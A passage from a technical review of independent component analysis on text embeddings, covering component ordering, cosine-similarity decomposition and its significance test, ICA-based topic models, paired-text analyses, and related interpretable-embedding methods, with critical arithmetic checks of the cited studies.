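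The team tested the method on GloVe vectors for 400,000 words. One stretch of the tour runs from Serbia and Croatia through Russia, the Czech Republic and Poland, Germany, France, Canada and Australia to English towns, and then to football leagues. Another goes from colours to light, space, aircraft, ships, storms and weather. The average cosine between neighbouring components was 0.244, compared with 0.017 when the components were sorted by skewness. Because the tour is designed to maximise this average, the team also ran a better test, using four GPT models as judges. They showed each model the top ten words of each component and asked which was more closely related to it, the next component on the tour or the next by skewness. All four chose the tour more often, GPT-3.5 Turbo by the smallest margin.

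A single line cannot keep all related components together. Italy, Spain and India are near the start of the tour, Germany and France come about 20 places later, and Greece is another 30 places on.

The full list of top words also shows the components that published examples leave out. Several consist of surnames of people who share a first name, such as "finnissy", "cerveris" and "stuhlbarg" for Michael, much like the David component in Musil and Mareček's news embeddings. One consists largely of web addresses. Another begins with "bhavsar", "beppe", "ayme", "kahrd" and "ripstein", which have no obvious connection. Sorting does not improve such components, but it makes them easier to find, because the more skewed components tended to have closer neighbours on the tour (the correlation was 0.43).

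The order also offers a way to shorten the vectors. The team cut the tour into equal stretches and merged the components in each into one. If a component has skewness γ, its weight in the merged score is

γ^(1/3)/√(Σγ^(2/3)),

where the sum runs over the components in the stretch. Two components with skewness 8 and 1 get weights of 0.89 and 0.45. A word that scores 10 on the first alone then has a merged score of 8.9, and a word that scores 10 on the second alone has 4.5. The merged score still has variance 1, but it no longer reveals which of the two properties a word has.

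With 20 merged components, the average correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the top 20 principal components and 0.20 for the 20 most skewed ICA components. On analogies, PCA was slightly ahead, with an accuracy of 0.09 against 0.07. The comparison with ICA is somewhat unequal because merging uses all 300 components, while selecting the 20 most skewed discards 280. Part of the improvement may therefore come from merging itself rather than from the order of the components.

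### Following a change of meaning

A word that changes its meaning should move from one component to another. Aida and Bollegala (2025) used this idea in *SCDTour* to study how English words changed in meaning between 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. They trained 200-dimensional Skip-gram embeddings on about 6.5 million words from each period and rotated one set to match the other. The benchmark has 37 target words with human ratings of how much each word's meaning changed.

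With all 200 axes, the strongest axis for "graft" in the earlier period had "flowering", "pear" and "deciduous" as its top words. In the later period, the strongest axis had "respiratory", "intestinal" and "pulmonary", as the word's use had shifted from horticulture to medicine. For "chairman", whose meaning was stable, the same axis was strongest in both periods, with words such as "vote", "election" and "senate".

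Aida and Bollegala wanted to keep such contrasts with fewer axes. They adapted Axis Tour by adding a second term to the cost of placing two axes next to each other:

cost = λ × (difference in importance) + (1 − λ) × (the term for meaning).

The importance of an axis is how much performance at detecting change drops when that axis is removed. With λ = 0, only meaning counts, as in Axis Tour.

With 20, 50 or 100 merged axes, λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.5 were better at ranking words by amount of change than PCA, ordinary ICA and the version with λ = 0. In word intrusion tests with three newer language models, Llama-3.1, Gemma-3 and Qwen3, the merged axes were about as readable as ICA components. With 20 axes and λ = 0.25, "graft" still moved from an axis with "pear", "vine" and "tree" to one with "respiratory", "chronic" and "infection". With λ = 0, the older meaning was lost, and the strongest axis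 for the earlier period had "amends", "precedence" and "necessary".

Merging worked less well for some words, such as "plane", whose meaning changed from a mathematical surface to an aircraft. With 100 axes and λ = 0.25, its later axis had "ship", "crew" and "aboard", but with 20 axes it had "earnings", "liquidate" and "regulator". Aida and Bollegala nevertheless count the word among their successes at 20 axes. With five axes, no method gave readable groups, since each merged axis combined 40 original ones.

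The gains in ranking may also be partly specific to the benchmark. Aida and Bollegala chose the embeddings' training settings based on performance on the same ranking task, and the importance of each axis depends on task performance too. With only 37 target words, such choices can easily fit the peculiarities of a few words.

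## Splitting a cosine similarity into contributions from components

A cosine similarity measures how alike two embeddings are, but doesn't show in what respect. ICA can help because the cosine of two whitened vectors is a sum with one term for each component. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) developed this idea in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, using 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for 400,000 words.

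### One term per component

Let s and s′ be the score vectors of two words. Dividing each by its length gives the normalised scores ŝ = s/‖s‖ and ŝ′ = s′/‖s′‖. Then

cos(s, s′) = sᵀs′/(‖s‖‖s′‖) = ŝ₁ŝ′₁ + ŝ₂ŝ′₂ + … + ŝ_dŝ′_d.

Each product is the contribution of one component. Since s = Rz and rotations preserve inner products, the sum of the products is also the cosine similarity of the whitened vectors z and z′.

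A contribution is positive if the two scores have the same sign, so a feature that both words lack still adds slightly to their similarity. For a feature present in 1% of words, the scores before normalisation are 9.95 and −0.10. The product is 99 if both words have the feature, −1 if only one does and 0.01 if neither does.

### "Ultraviolet" and "light"

The main example in the paper is the pair "ultraviolet" and "light", which has a cosine of 0.485:

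| Component | Score of "ultraviolet" | Score of "light" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| [spectrum] | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.296 |
| [chemistry] | 0.265 | 0.114 | 0.030 |
| [function words] | 0.06 | 0.379 | 0.022 |
| [boxing] | 0.06 | 0.230 | 0.014 |
| Other 296 components | | | 0.123 |
| Total | | | 0.485 |

[spectrum] supplies 61% of the total. "Light" also has a high score on [boxing], probably because of weight classes such as light heavyweight, but [boxing] adds little because "ultraviolet" has a low score on it.

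PCA gives the same total but spreads it more evenly. Its five largest contributions are between 0.017 and 0.024 and together make up 21% of the cosine, compared with 76% for ICA's five largest. They are also hard to interpret. For example, the second largest comes from a component whose top words are "zhongshan", "solar", "optical", "shyh" and "electrics". Any other rotation would also split the cosine of 0.485 into 300 terms. The argument for ICA is that its split has a few large terms on components that people can label.

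However, the explanation is partly circular. The two highest-scoring words on [spectrum] are "light" and "ultraviolet", so the label of the component that accounts for their similarity comes partly from those same words. The problem is worse in the paper's example from Pythia-160m, a small language model, where a component called [light] contributes 0.388 of a cosine similarity of 0.699. At least eight of its top ten tokens are occurrences of "light" or "ultraviolet", and the team had deliberately included sentences containing "ultraviolet" in the data.

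The cosine similarity of "ultraviolet" and "spacecraft" is 0.260, of which the component [space] contributes 0.155 and [spectrum] 0.073. One component can contribute more than the whole cosine, because other contributions can be negative. For "ultraviolet" and "salts", the cosine is 0.141, but [chemistry] contributes 0.159 and the other components add up to −0.018.

A component can also make a negative contribution, which lowers the similarity of two words. Yamagiwa and colleagues set the score of "woman" to zero on a component they labelled [female], whose top words are "her", "wife", "mother", "daughter" and "actress". The inner product of "woman" with "mother" fell from 0.632 to 0.467, while its inner product with "man" rose from 0.679 to 0.720, which made "man" the nearest word. So [female] had contributed −0.041 to the similarity of "woman" and "man". But "girl", "female" and "women"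 stayed among the ten nearest words, which suggests that other components also carry information about gender.

### A test for large scores and contributions

With 300 components, a user needs a rule for choosing which to report. The team proposes a significance test that treats the normalised scores as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. For d = 300 the standard deviation is 0.058, so the score of 0.535 for "ultraviolet" on [spectrum] is 9.3 standard deviations above zero. The probability of a score at least this high under this distribution (the p-value) is about 10⁻²⁰.

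Contributions need a different distribution. *Single-particle eigenstate thermalization in quantum-chaotic quadratic Hamiltonians* (2021), a physics paper, derives the density of the product y of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance σ². Its formula is K₀(|y|/σ²)/(πσ²), where K₀ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. Setting σ² = 1/d gives the team's density for a contribution:

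(d/π)K₀(d|y|).

According to *The basic distributional theory for the product of zero mean correlated normal* (2021), K₀(x) grows like −log x near zero and shrinks like e⁻ˣ/√x for large x. The density therefore has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The density's standard deviation is 1/d, or 0.0033, so the contribution of 0.296 from [spectrum] is 89 standard deviations above zero, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

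Among 300 components, a few will look unusual by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of components, up to a maximum of 1. The team keeps a component if its corrected p-value is below 0.05. With 300 components, this means keeping scores above 0.207 and contributions above about 0.0225.

"Ultraviolet" passes on [spectrum], [chemistry] and [space], and "light" passes on [spectrum], [function words] and [boxing]. The pair passes on [spectrum] and [chemistry], although "light" does not pass on [chemistry]. The team acknowledges this inconsistency, which arises because one word's high score can make up for the other's modest score. Of the principal components, "ultraviolet" passes on none, "light" on two and the pair on one.

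### What the p-values can mean

The test assumes normal scores, but ICA chooses its axes to make the scores as far from normal as it can.

To derive the normal distribution, the team first considers two random vectors with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Their inner product is a sum of d independent terms, so by the central limit theorem their cosine is approximately normal with variance 1/d. The team then applies this result to a normalised score, which is the cosine between a word's vector and an axis. But in the ICA coordinates an axis has a single non-zero entry, so the sum has only one term and the theorem doesn't apply. The team argues that the word and the axis are "almost random" relative to each other in the original coordinates. That is doubtful for an axis that ICA selected because a few words have extreme scores on it.

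As evidence for the theory, Yamagiwa and colleagues report histograms that closely match the two curves, and an inverse variance of 300.005 for the scores. The variance is weak evidence, because each word's squared scores add up to 1 and so average 1/300 whatever their distribution. The histograms mostly reflect the many scores near zero, while the test depends on the tails, where the normal distribution fits badly. It predicts about 10⁻¹² scores above 0.535 among the 120 million in the table, but [spectrum] alone has one, the 0.554 of "light".

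The p-value has a valid meaning if the word is fixed and the axis is random. In 300 dimensions, any word's score along a randomly chosen direction is nearly normal with variance 1/300. A p-value of 10⁻²⁰ means that a random direction would almost never fit "ultraviolet" as well as [spectrum] does. It does not measure how common such scores are among words. "Ultraviolet" ranks second of 400,000 words on [spectrum], so the proportion of words scoring at least as high is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The p-value and the proportion can differ by much more than this. If 1% of words have a feature, a word with that feature would typically get a normalised score of about 0.5 on the feature's component, and a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

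The test has a further problem when applied to contributions, even on random axes. It assumes that the two words' scores are independent, but along a random direction their correlation equals the words' cosine similarity. With a correlation of 0.485, a random direction has about a 0.2% chance of a contribution above 0.0225, over ten times the chance the test assumes. A set of 300 random directions would produce 0.65 such contributions on average, so the one PCA contribution that passed is unremarkable.

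The test is also lenient when one of the words has a very high score. Since "ultraviolet" scores 0.535 on [spectrum], any word that scores above 0.042 on that component passes as sharing it with "ultraviolet". If the scores were normally distributed, 23% of the vocabulary would pass.

A component can pass the test without being meaningful. In one sentence about the ultraviolet light in tanning salons, the GPT-2 vectors of "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.576. The five largest contributions to it all pass, including one from [occupations], whose top tokens include "restaurant", "proposal" and "project", and one from [rainstorm].

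The Bonferroni correction does not require independent components. This matters because some dependencies remain between them, which Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) mapped in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*. But the correction accounts only for the number of components, not the number of words. Someone who searched all 400,000 words for significant scores would expect about 20,000 to pass by chance, even if the normal model were correct. The test is best used as a consistent cut-off for listing components. To judge whether a score is rare among words, it is simpler to look up its rank on the component.

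### How many contributions are needed

In earlier tests, the same group kept only each word's largest scores. In the 2024 paper, the team computed all 300 products for a pair and then added up only the p largest. The table shows the average correlation with human ratings over eight collections of word pairs, and the average accuracy over 30 sets of analogies, counting only the top-ranked answer.

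| Products kept | Similarity: PCA | Similarity: ICA | Analogies: PCA | Analogies: ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Ten ICA contributions keep 83% of the correlation with human ratings but only 41% of the accuracy on analogies. The team suggests that ICA's advantage over PCA is smaller on analogies because the search vector combines three words. The advantage also varies between analogy tasks. With ten contributions, ICA scored 0.62 and PCA 0.24 on the capitals of well-known countries, but PCA was slightly ahead on nationality adjectives, at 0.52 to 0.49.

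A partial sum can also be used in place of the full cosine. Across the word pairs in the similarity tests, the sum of the ten largest products correlated with the cosine at 0.88 for ICA and 0.76 for PCA. With 100 products, both correlations were 0.98.

These results support short explanations, but they do not make the vectors smaller, because the ten largest products differ from pair to pair and finding them requires computing all 300. "Largest" here means most positive, so a short list leaves out the components on which the two words have opposite signs. For "ultraviolet" and "salts", the largest product alone exceeds the true cosine.

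### What normalisation changes

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested whether normalising the scores makes components easier to read. They used the same automatic intrusion score as in 2023, except that they took the median over components instead of the mean. Normalisation raised the score from 1.19 to 1.40 for ICA and from 0.86 to 1.06 for PCA.

Some of this gain may come from the measuring method. The score compares distances between the top words with distances to an outsider, and the team measured both in whichever version of the embedding it was testing. Without normalisation, words with long vectors tend to rank high, and long vectors are far apart. Two unrelated vectors of length 2 at right angles are 2.83 apart, but either is only 2.24 from an unrelated vector of length 1. The ratio of outsider distance to top-word distance is then 0.79, even though the outsider is no closer in meaning.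 Normalisation both removes this effect and changes the top words, and the test doesn't separate the two.

The team's comparison of rankings is more direct evidence. On the one component the team plotted, words with long vectors often ranked high even when the component was not among their own strongest. This pattern disappeared after normalisation. The top words are then more likely to be ones for which the component matters, and a label should be based on such words.

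### The cosine that a search system computes

The identity applies to centred and whitened vectors, as Yamagiwa and colleagues point out among the paper's limitations. A retrieval system usually compares the original embeddings, and the identity does not explain those cosines. If μ is the average embedding and two texts have centred embeddings x = Ms and x′ = Ms′, the inner product of their original embeddings is

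(x + μ)ᵀ(x′ + μ) = sᵀMᵀMs′ + μᵀ(x + x′) + μᵀμ.

The terms with μ don't belong to any component. In the first term, MᵀM is generally not diagonal, so every component of one text interacts with every component of the other. With 300 components, there are 300 direct terms and 89,700 cross terms.

The small example from the section on PCA has a mean of zero and

MᵀM = [[5, 3], [3, 2]].

The embedding (2, 1) contains only the first source and (1, 1) contains only the second, so their inner product of 3 comes entirely from the cross term. Whitening, as shown earlier, lowers their cosine from 0.95 to 0. Each component's contribution is then also 0, so the ICA split doesn't account for any of the original 0.95.

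*COMET* (2026) also separates direct and cross terms, in models that place sounds and their captions in a shared space. In many of these models, the leading direct terms made up most of the similarity, but this need not hold for text embeddings.

One way to assign the cross terms is to credit each component with the inner product of its part of the first embedding and the whole second embedding, plus the same quantity with the embeddings swapped. In the small example, each source gets a credit of 3. The credits add up to 6, twice the inner product, so halving them gives a complete split. Each source then gets 1.5, even though neither is present in both embeddings. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) proves a theorem with the same factor of two for image embeddings that a set of concept vectors can reconstruct exactly.

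The system could instead rank texts by the whitened cosine, and the ICA contributions would then explain its rankings exactly. This could worsen the results, since whitening lowered the scores of the full Skip-gram vectors in the 2023 tests.

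## Components of sentence and document embeddings

When each row of X is a sentence or document, every text has a score on each component, but reading the highest-scoring texts takes much longer than reading five words. Methods for document embeddings therefore need a way to associate words with components. They also tend to fit far fewer components than the embeddings have dimensions, which changes what ICA can find.

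### Topics as axes

A topic model summarises a collection of documents as a list of subjects, each described by a few words. Semantic Signal Separation (S³), which first appeared in 2024, treats the subjects as independent axes of an embedding space. Its developers released it in Turftopic, a Python package for topic models. The method has five steps:

1. Encode every document with a sentence embedding model. The package uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default, which gives 384 numbers per document.
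2. Centre the embeddings, keep the N principal components with the most variance, and whiten them. N is the number of topics, 10 by default.
3. Run FastICA to find the rotation R. The unmixing matrix W = RK then gives each document a score on each of the N topics.
4. Encode every word in the vocabulary as if it were a document, subtract the average document embedding, and multiply by W. Each word now has N scores as well.
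5. Rank the words on each topic.

The package offers three formulas for the ranking. Let s be the vector of a word's scores and sⱼ its score on topic j. Then

axial = sⱼ,
angular = sⱼ/‖s‖,
combined = sⱼ³/‖s‖.

The angular value is the normalised score that Yamagiwa and colleagues used for words. The combined value is the square of the axial value times the angular one, so it favours words that are far out along the axis and also close to it. Cubing keeps the sign. Three invented words show how much the choice can matter:

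| Word | Length of s | Axial | Angular | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| B | 4.5 | 4 | 0.89 | 14.2 |
| C | 1.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Each formula ranks a different word first. The angular formula ranks C first because its embedding lies almost exactly along this topic's axis, although C is only weakly related to any topic.

The fourth step assumes that a single word and a long document are comparable inputs. Sentence models mostly learn from longer texts, so the embeddings of single words may all be shifted in the same direction relative to those of documents. This would add the same amount to every word's score on a given topic, which leaves the axial ranking unchanged but can change the other two.

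### Reading both ends of an axis

An ICA axis has two ends, and the lowest-scoring words can be as informative as the highest-scoring ones. In most topic models, by contrast, the amount of a topic in a document can't be negative. In a collection of machine-learning abstracts, for instance, an ICA axis might have words about graphs at the top and words about adversarial attacks at the bottom, so a label based only on the top words would leave out one of the two subjects.

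In a 2026 study of text embedding models, Myntti and colleagues fitted ICA to embeddings of science questions and their answers. They labelled the components with 10,000 common words, much as S³ does. The component that best separated questions from answers had words such as "rope", "worm", "needle" and "meters" at one end, and "education", "opinions", "justice" and "teachers" at the other. Myntti and colleagues interpreted the concrete words as typical answers and the others as the vocabulary of questioning and education.

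A two-ended axis can also hide information. An abstract about adversarial attacks on graphs might get 2 units from one subject and −2 from the other, giving it a score of 0, the same as an abstract about neither. Many components also have only one meaningful end. If a topic is present in 1% of documents, all the documents without it score about −0.10, and the lowest-scoring ones differ from the others without it only by noise. It makes sense to check that the scores have a tail at the negative end before naming that end.

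Principal components, like independent components, can be interpreted by reading the texts at both ends. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of positive feedback online, uses principal components of sentence embeddings of Reddit posts. For each component, it gives a language model the 30 highest-scoring and 30 lowest-scoring posts. The model must propose three interpretations and support each with a short snippet from either end.

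Users who find negative scores confusing can choose SensTopic, a variant of S³ in the same package. It uses a semi-nonnegative factorisation, which allows negative entries in the directions but not in a document's topic scores. Turftopic can also choose the number of topics for this variant with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit to the data against the number of parameters.

### Whether independence makes the topics better

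In its developers' tests against other topic models, with between 10 and 50 topics, S³ produced diverse and highly coherent topics: different topics had different top words, and the top words within a topic belonged together. S³ also needs no preprocessing, whereas models based on word counts usually work better after common words such as "the" are removed. It was on average 4.5 times as fast as the runner-up, BERTopic, which clusters the document embeddings.

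These results show that S³ is a practical topic model, but they don't show that independence is the reason. The published comparison doesn't include a version of S³ that uses PCA instead of ICA, which might achieve some of the same results. After whitening, the axes stay perpendicular under any rotation, so even a random rotation would tend to give topics with different top words. Coherence is more likely to be a benefit of ICA. In the word embeddings of Yamagiwa and colleagues, the top words on ICA axes were much closer together than those on PCA axes, although part of that difference came from heavy tails alone.

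The speed does not depend on independence either. With 10,000 documents and ten topics, one iteration of FastICA takes about 2 million multiplications, compared with 1.2 trillion for a layer of GPT-2 Small. PCA, which S³ has to run anyway, would be even faster.

The missing comparison is easy to run, since Turftopic's decomposition step can use PCA or almost any other dimensionality reduction method. A fair test would keep the documents, encoder and whitening the same, change only the rotation, and repeat each run with several random seeds. The developers used a single seed for each setting, so they didn't measure how much the topics or their quality vary from run to run.

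### What a small number of topics leaves out

When set to extract ten topics, FastICA first discards everything outside the top ten principal components and then rotates what remains, so it does not search the whole space for the ten most independent directions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) confirms this numerically for satellite image embeddings. The share of variance explained by k ICA components was within 0.001 of the share explained by the first k principal components, because both sets span the same subspace.

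This first step works against topics that ICA would find easily. If a fraction p of the documents have a topic, and the topic shifts their embeddings by a vector of length a, it adds variance p(1 − p)a² in that direction. For two topics with the same shift, the figures are:

| Share of documents | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16a² | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.0099a² | 95 |

PCA favours the common topic, whose distribution has nearly the same kurtosis as a Gaussian. The rare topic's kurtosis differs far more from a Gaussian's, but the topic needs a shift four times as long to add as much variance. If its direction is not among the top N principal components, rotating them cannot recover it.

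When a collection has more topics than the user requests, the topics that remain after dimension reduction must share axes. Some will appear together at one end of an axis and others at opposite ends, though they may have nothing in common. Requesting more topics later can change all of them, because ICA chooses a new rotation of a larger space. The first ten principal components, by contrast, stay the same when a user requests 20. A topic that splits in two when the requested number doubles may have been a mixture, but the split might also separate two aspects of a real subject.

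### Differences between paired texts

Myntti and colleagues used a small number of components to investigate why some embedding models do better than others. They used paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation. The 25 models they studied ranged from one with 8 million parameters to several with more than 7 billion, and included three closed models from OpenAI and Google.

For each model and data set, Myntti and colleagues embedded both texts of every pair and fitted 32 ICA components to all the embeddings together. They then subtracted one text's component scores from its partner's, took absolute values, and averaged them over all pairs to get one average difference per component. If language is the main difference between English sentences and their French translations, and the model represents it as a direction, one component should have a much larger average difference than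 the others, which they call a peak.

They measured how prominent the peak is with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For n numbers with mean m, it is

G = Σᵢⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|/(2n²m).

G is 0 if all the differences are equal and approaches 1 if one component accounts for all of the difference. The team then ranked the models by G and by their scores on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard set of tests for embeddings, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. For comparison, they also measured neighbour overlap, the extent to which a text and its partner have the same ten nearest neighbours.

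| Data | Pairs per set | Peak, 32 components | Peak, 64 components | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, 10 languages | 5,000 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Science questions and answers | 937 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Web questions and answers, 13 languages | 5,000 | −0.16 to 0.76 | −0.55 to 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Contradicting passages, 4 languages | 90 | 0.41 to 0.71 | 0.27 to 0.61 | −0.23 to 0.39 |
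| News articles and summaries | 80 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

These correlations are for texts without an added instruction. The results for the web questions cover only 18 of the models, because the benchmark was too expensive to run on the largest ones and no scores were published for the closed ones.

For translations, the peak predicted the ranking of the models well in every language. For web questions, it worked in German and French but not in Greek, Persian or Hindi. Neighbour overlap, which needs no ICA, predicted performance better than the peak on most of the data, and the peak was better only for the contradicting passages.

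Some of the correlation for translations may reflect the difference between multilingual and English-only models. Several of the 25 models are English-only and do badly at matching English sentences with Greek or Japanese ones, so a measure that only distinguished the two groups would still correlate substantially with the benchmark.

### What the shuffling test shows

To find out what the peak depends on, Myntti and colleagues kept the fitted components but shuffled the targets, pairing each English sentence with a random Greek sentence instead of its translation. The correlation with benchmark scores fell from 0.904 to 0.218. For contradicting English passages, shuffling made almost no difference (0.414 before and 0.436 after).

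The team concludes that for translations, ICA mainly captures a "local" signal that depends on the correct pairing. In its account, the differences between true pairs align with one component in a good model, and shuffling the pairs disrupts this alignment.

Some arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation. Half of the texts are in English and half in Greek, and every component has variance 1, so a component that encoded language perfectly would give every English sentence a score of 1 and every Greek sentence a score of −1, or the reverse. The difference would be 2 for every pair, whether or not the two sentences are translations, so shuffling the pairs can't lower this peak. Shuffling does raise the average difference on other components, because two unrelated texts differ by about 1.13 on average on a component with a Gaussian distribution, while a sentence and its translation should be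 much closer.

Suppose that the other 31 components all have the same average difference:

| Case | Language component | Each other component | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations very close | 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Translations less close | 2 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| Shuffled pairs | 2 | 1.13 | 0.02 |

The Gini coefficient in the first row is more than double that in the second, although language is equally well isolated in both. A prominent peak can therefore mean only that the model puts translations close together in every other respect. The translation benchmark tests almost the same thing, because a model must find a sentence's translation among many candidates. This would also explain why shuffling left all the models with similar Gini coefficients and lowered those of the best models the most.

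Real components will be less tidy than these, and the team's figures don't separate the height of the peak from the level of the rest. Reporting the two separately would show whether good models encode language more linearly. The team also reports no comparison with principal components. Since it knows which side of a pair each text belongs to, it could even compute the average difference between the two sides without searching for independent directions.

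A model scores higher on the benchmark when it places contradicting passages far apart. Myntti and colleagues argue that a general separation between the two sides is enough for this, which would explain why it hardly matters exactly which passages are paired.

### Choosing 32 components

The team chose 32 components after also trying 64, 128, and the numbers needed to retain 50% and 90% of the variance. The peaks were clearest with 32 and 64 components. With large numbers of components, ICA produced no peak or failed to converge, which the team attributes to small, homogeneous data sets.

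The number of components matters little for translations but a great deal for web questions. In Bulgarian, the correlation between the peak and the benchmark was 0.29 with 32 components and −0.48 with 64. In Persian, it went from −0.16 to −0.55. Myntti and colleagues say that the results with 64 components support the same conclusions, which is true in that web questions are inconsistent either way. But someone who looked at only one of these languages would draw a different conclusion depending on the number of components.

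The smallest data sets are also close to the conditions for overlearning. By the earlier rule, an axis that points straight at one typical text adds d²/n to the average fourth power of the scores. For 80 articles and their summaries, this is 6.4 with 32 components and 26 with 64, compared with 0.1 and 0.4 for 5,000 translation pairs. Overlearning may be one reason why the common words closest to the peak formed no clear group for the summaries or the contradicting passages.

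For translations, the words did relate to language, though not always clearly. For English and Finnish sentences embedded with llama-embed-nemotron-8b, one end had "quotations", "quote", "maybe" and "remember", and the other had Finnish words, including "suomennos" (a translation into Finnish).

The team also found one embedding coordinate with a very large weight in this component's row of the unmixing matrix. From this and a similar case in Japanese, the team infers that such tasks rely on only one or two dimensions of the embedding. The weights alone can't establish that, because a coordinate with a small variance needs a large weight to have much effect on the score. The row that computes a component's score can also point in a very different direction from the column that adds the component to the embedding, as the section on FastICA explained. Multiplying each weight by the standard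 deviation of its coordinate would give a better idea of the coordinate's influence.

### Shorter embeddings for measuring similarity

ICA has also been used to shorten sentence embeddings. *Exploring Dimensionality Reduction Techniques in Multilingual Transformers* (Huertas-García, Martín and colleagues, 2022) compares it with PCA, several nonlinear methods and deleting coordinates with little variance. The study tested five multilingual models on a benchmark of sentence pairs in 16 languages, measuring how well cosine similarities agreed with human ratings. More than 180,000 sentences were available for fitting.

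On models that had received no training for this task, ICA gave the best result every time:

| Model | Original dimensions | Original correlation | Best with ICA | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 768 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 209 |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 768 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 169 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 768 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 249 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 1,024 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1,024 |
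| LaBSE | 768 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 129 |

ICA also matched the original correlation with 49 to 89 dimensions, an average reduction of 92%, while PCA needed 89 to 209. Huertas-García and colleagues suggest that ICA does better because it extracts independent, non-Gaussian variables and so handles noise in the embeddings well.

That explanation can't be right because rotating whitened data leaves every cosine unchanged. The ICA program whitened the data, while the PCA program apparently kept the original variances, since the study lists no whitening among its settings. The study also rescaled every coordinate to variance 1 before PCA but not before ICA. The advantage of ICA in this experiment must come from these differences in scaling.

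The clearest case is XLM-RoBERTa large, whose best result used all 1,024 dimensions, so the rise from 0.29 to 0.54 comes entirely from centring and whitening. Whitening may also explain why LaBSE's correlation peaked at 129 dimensions and then declined. It gives every principal component equal weight, so as more dimensions are kept, directions that contain mostly noise count as much as useful ones.

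*WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies PCA whitening to sentence embeddings without the further rotation that ICA adds. Whitening alone is enough for anyone who only needs cosine similarities. For multilingual BERT, fitting all 768 ICA components took 53 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for PCA.

The benefit largely disappears once a model has been trained to judge similarity. After this training, ICA was the best method for only one of the five models, where it raised the correlation from 0.705 to 0.712. Even with the best method for each model, the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.255). *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Based on its experiments, it conjectures that whitening improves similarity judgements only for models without fine-tuning, and it advises against whitening for classification. Whitening is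 therefore a poor default for current sentence embedding models, most of which have been fine-tuned to compare texts. Someone who wants readable components can still apply ICA and keep the original embeddings for search.

### Questions and binary codes

Several newer methods are designed to make text embeddings interpretable without assuming independent sources. Sparse autoencoders are one example, and a later section compares them with ICA. In *Semantic Geometry of Sentence Embeddings*, Tehenan (2025) uses information theory to find interpretable directions and combines them to represent richer meanings.

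A more direct approach is to start with the labels. In a question-based embedding, each dimension is the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is it about health?". Readers can then see why two texts are similar by looking at the questions answered yes for both. The drawback is that a good embedding may need more than 10,000 questions.

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, arrange the questions in four levels. They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice more. A language model writes questions that separate each cluster from the others. After near-duplicates are removed, the levels have 213, 861, 3,462 and 13,914 questions. Each specific question has a more general parent, so an explanation can use one question about insects instead of several about kinds of insect.

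The deepest level of questions performed best at measuring similarity, clustering texts and retrieving documents, but it was only slightly better than the third level, which had far fewer questions for readers to check. When the number of questions was limited, general questions worked better than the same number drawn at random from a deeper level. Broad distinctions therefore seem better for a short embedding, much as PCA keeps common topics before rare ones.

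These dimensions have clear labels from the start, whereas someone has to work out what an ICA component means. To save time, Oda and colleagues train a small regression model for each question to predict the answer from an ordinary embedding. These predictions can be wrong for a particular text, and a wrong "yes" looks the same as a correct one.

Binary codes are much shorter. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, train a network to turn an embedding into 8 to 32 bits, from which a linear decoder rebuilds the original vector as closely as possible. As with ICA components, people have to interpret each bit afterwards by reading the texts for which it is on.

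In the main example, 127,600 news items each received 16 bits, with a target of six switched on. Each bit was on in 34% to 40% of the items, because the training objective encourages equal use. The bits therefore divide the news very differently than ICA does, since ICA's most strongly non-Gaussian components tend to reflect rare features. No single bit could mark only a subject found in 1% of the items, although a combination of bits might.

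The bits are not independent either. The objective penalizes covariance, but Iacus and Qi note that this guarantees neither independence nor readability. Of the 120 pairs of bits, 43 were on together more often than they would be if the bits were independent. The complete codes sorted the news into 12,174 patterns, and the 422 most common covered half the items. Because these patterns depend partly on the network's random starting point, Iacus and Qi advise against treating them as a unique set of categories.

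## Whether the same components return across runs, languages and models

FastICA starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same embeddings can return different components. A component that appears only from certain starting points is weak evidence about the embeddings. If a component returns across runs and also appears in another language or model, it probably reflects something about the words themselves.

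### Comparing two runs

Because the sign and order of components are arbitrary, one compares two runs by computing the correlation between every component of the first and every component of the second, ignoring the sign. Both runs rotate the same whitened data z, so their scores are Rz and R′z, and the table of correlations is

Cov(Rz, R′z) = RR′ᵀ.

This matrix is orthogonal, so the squared entries in each row add up to 1. If the two runs agree completely, each row has one entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere.

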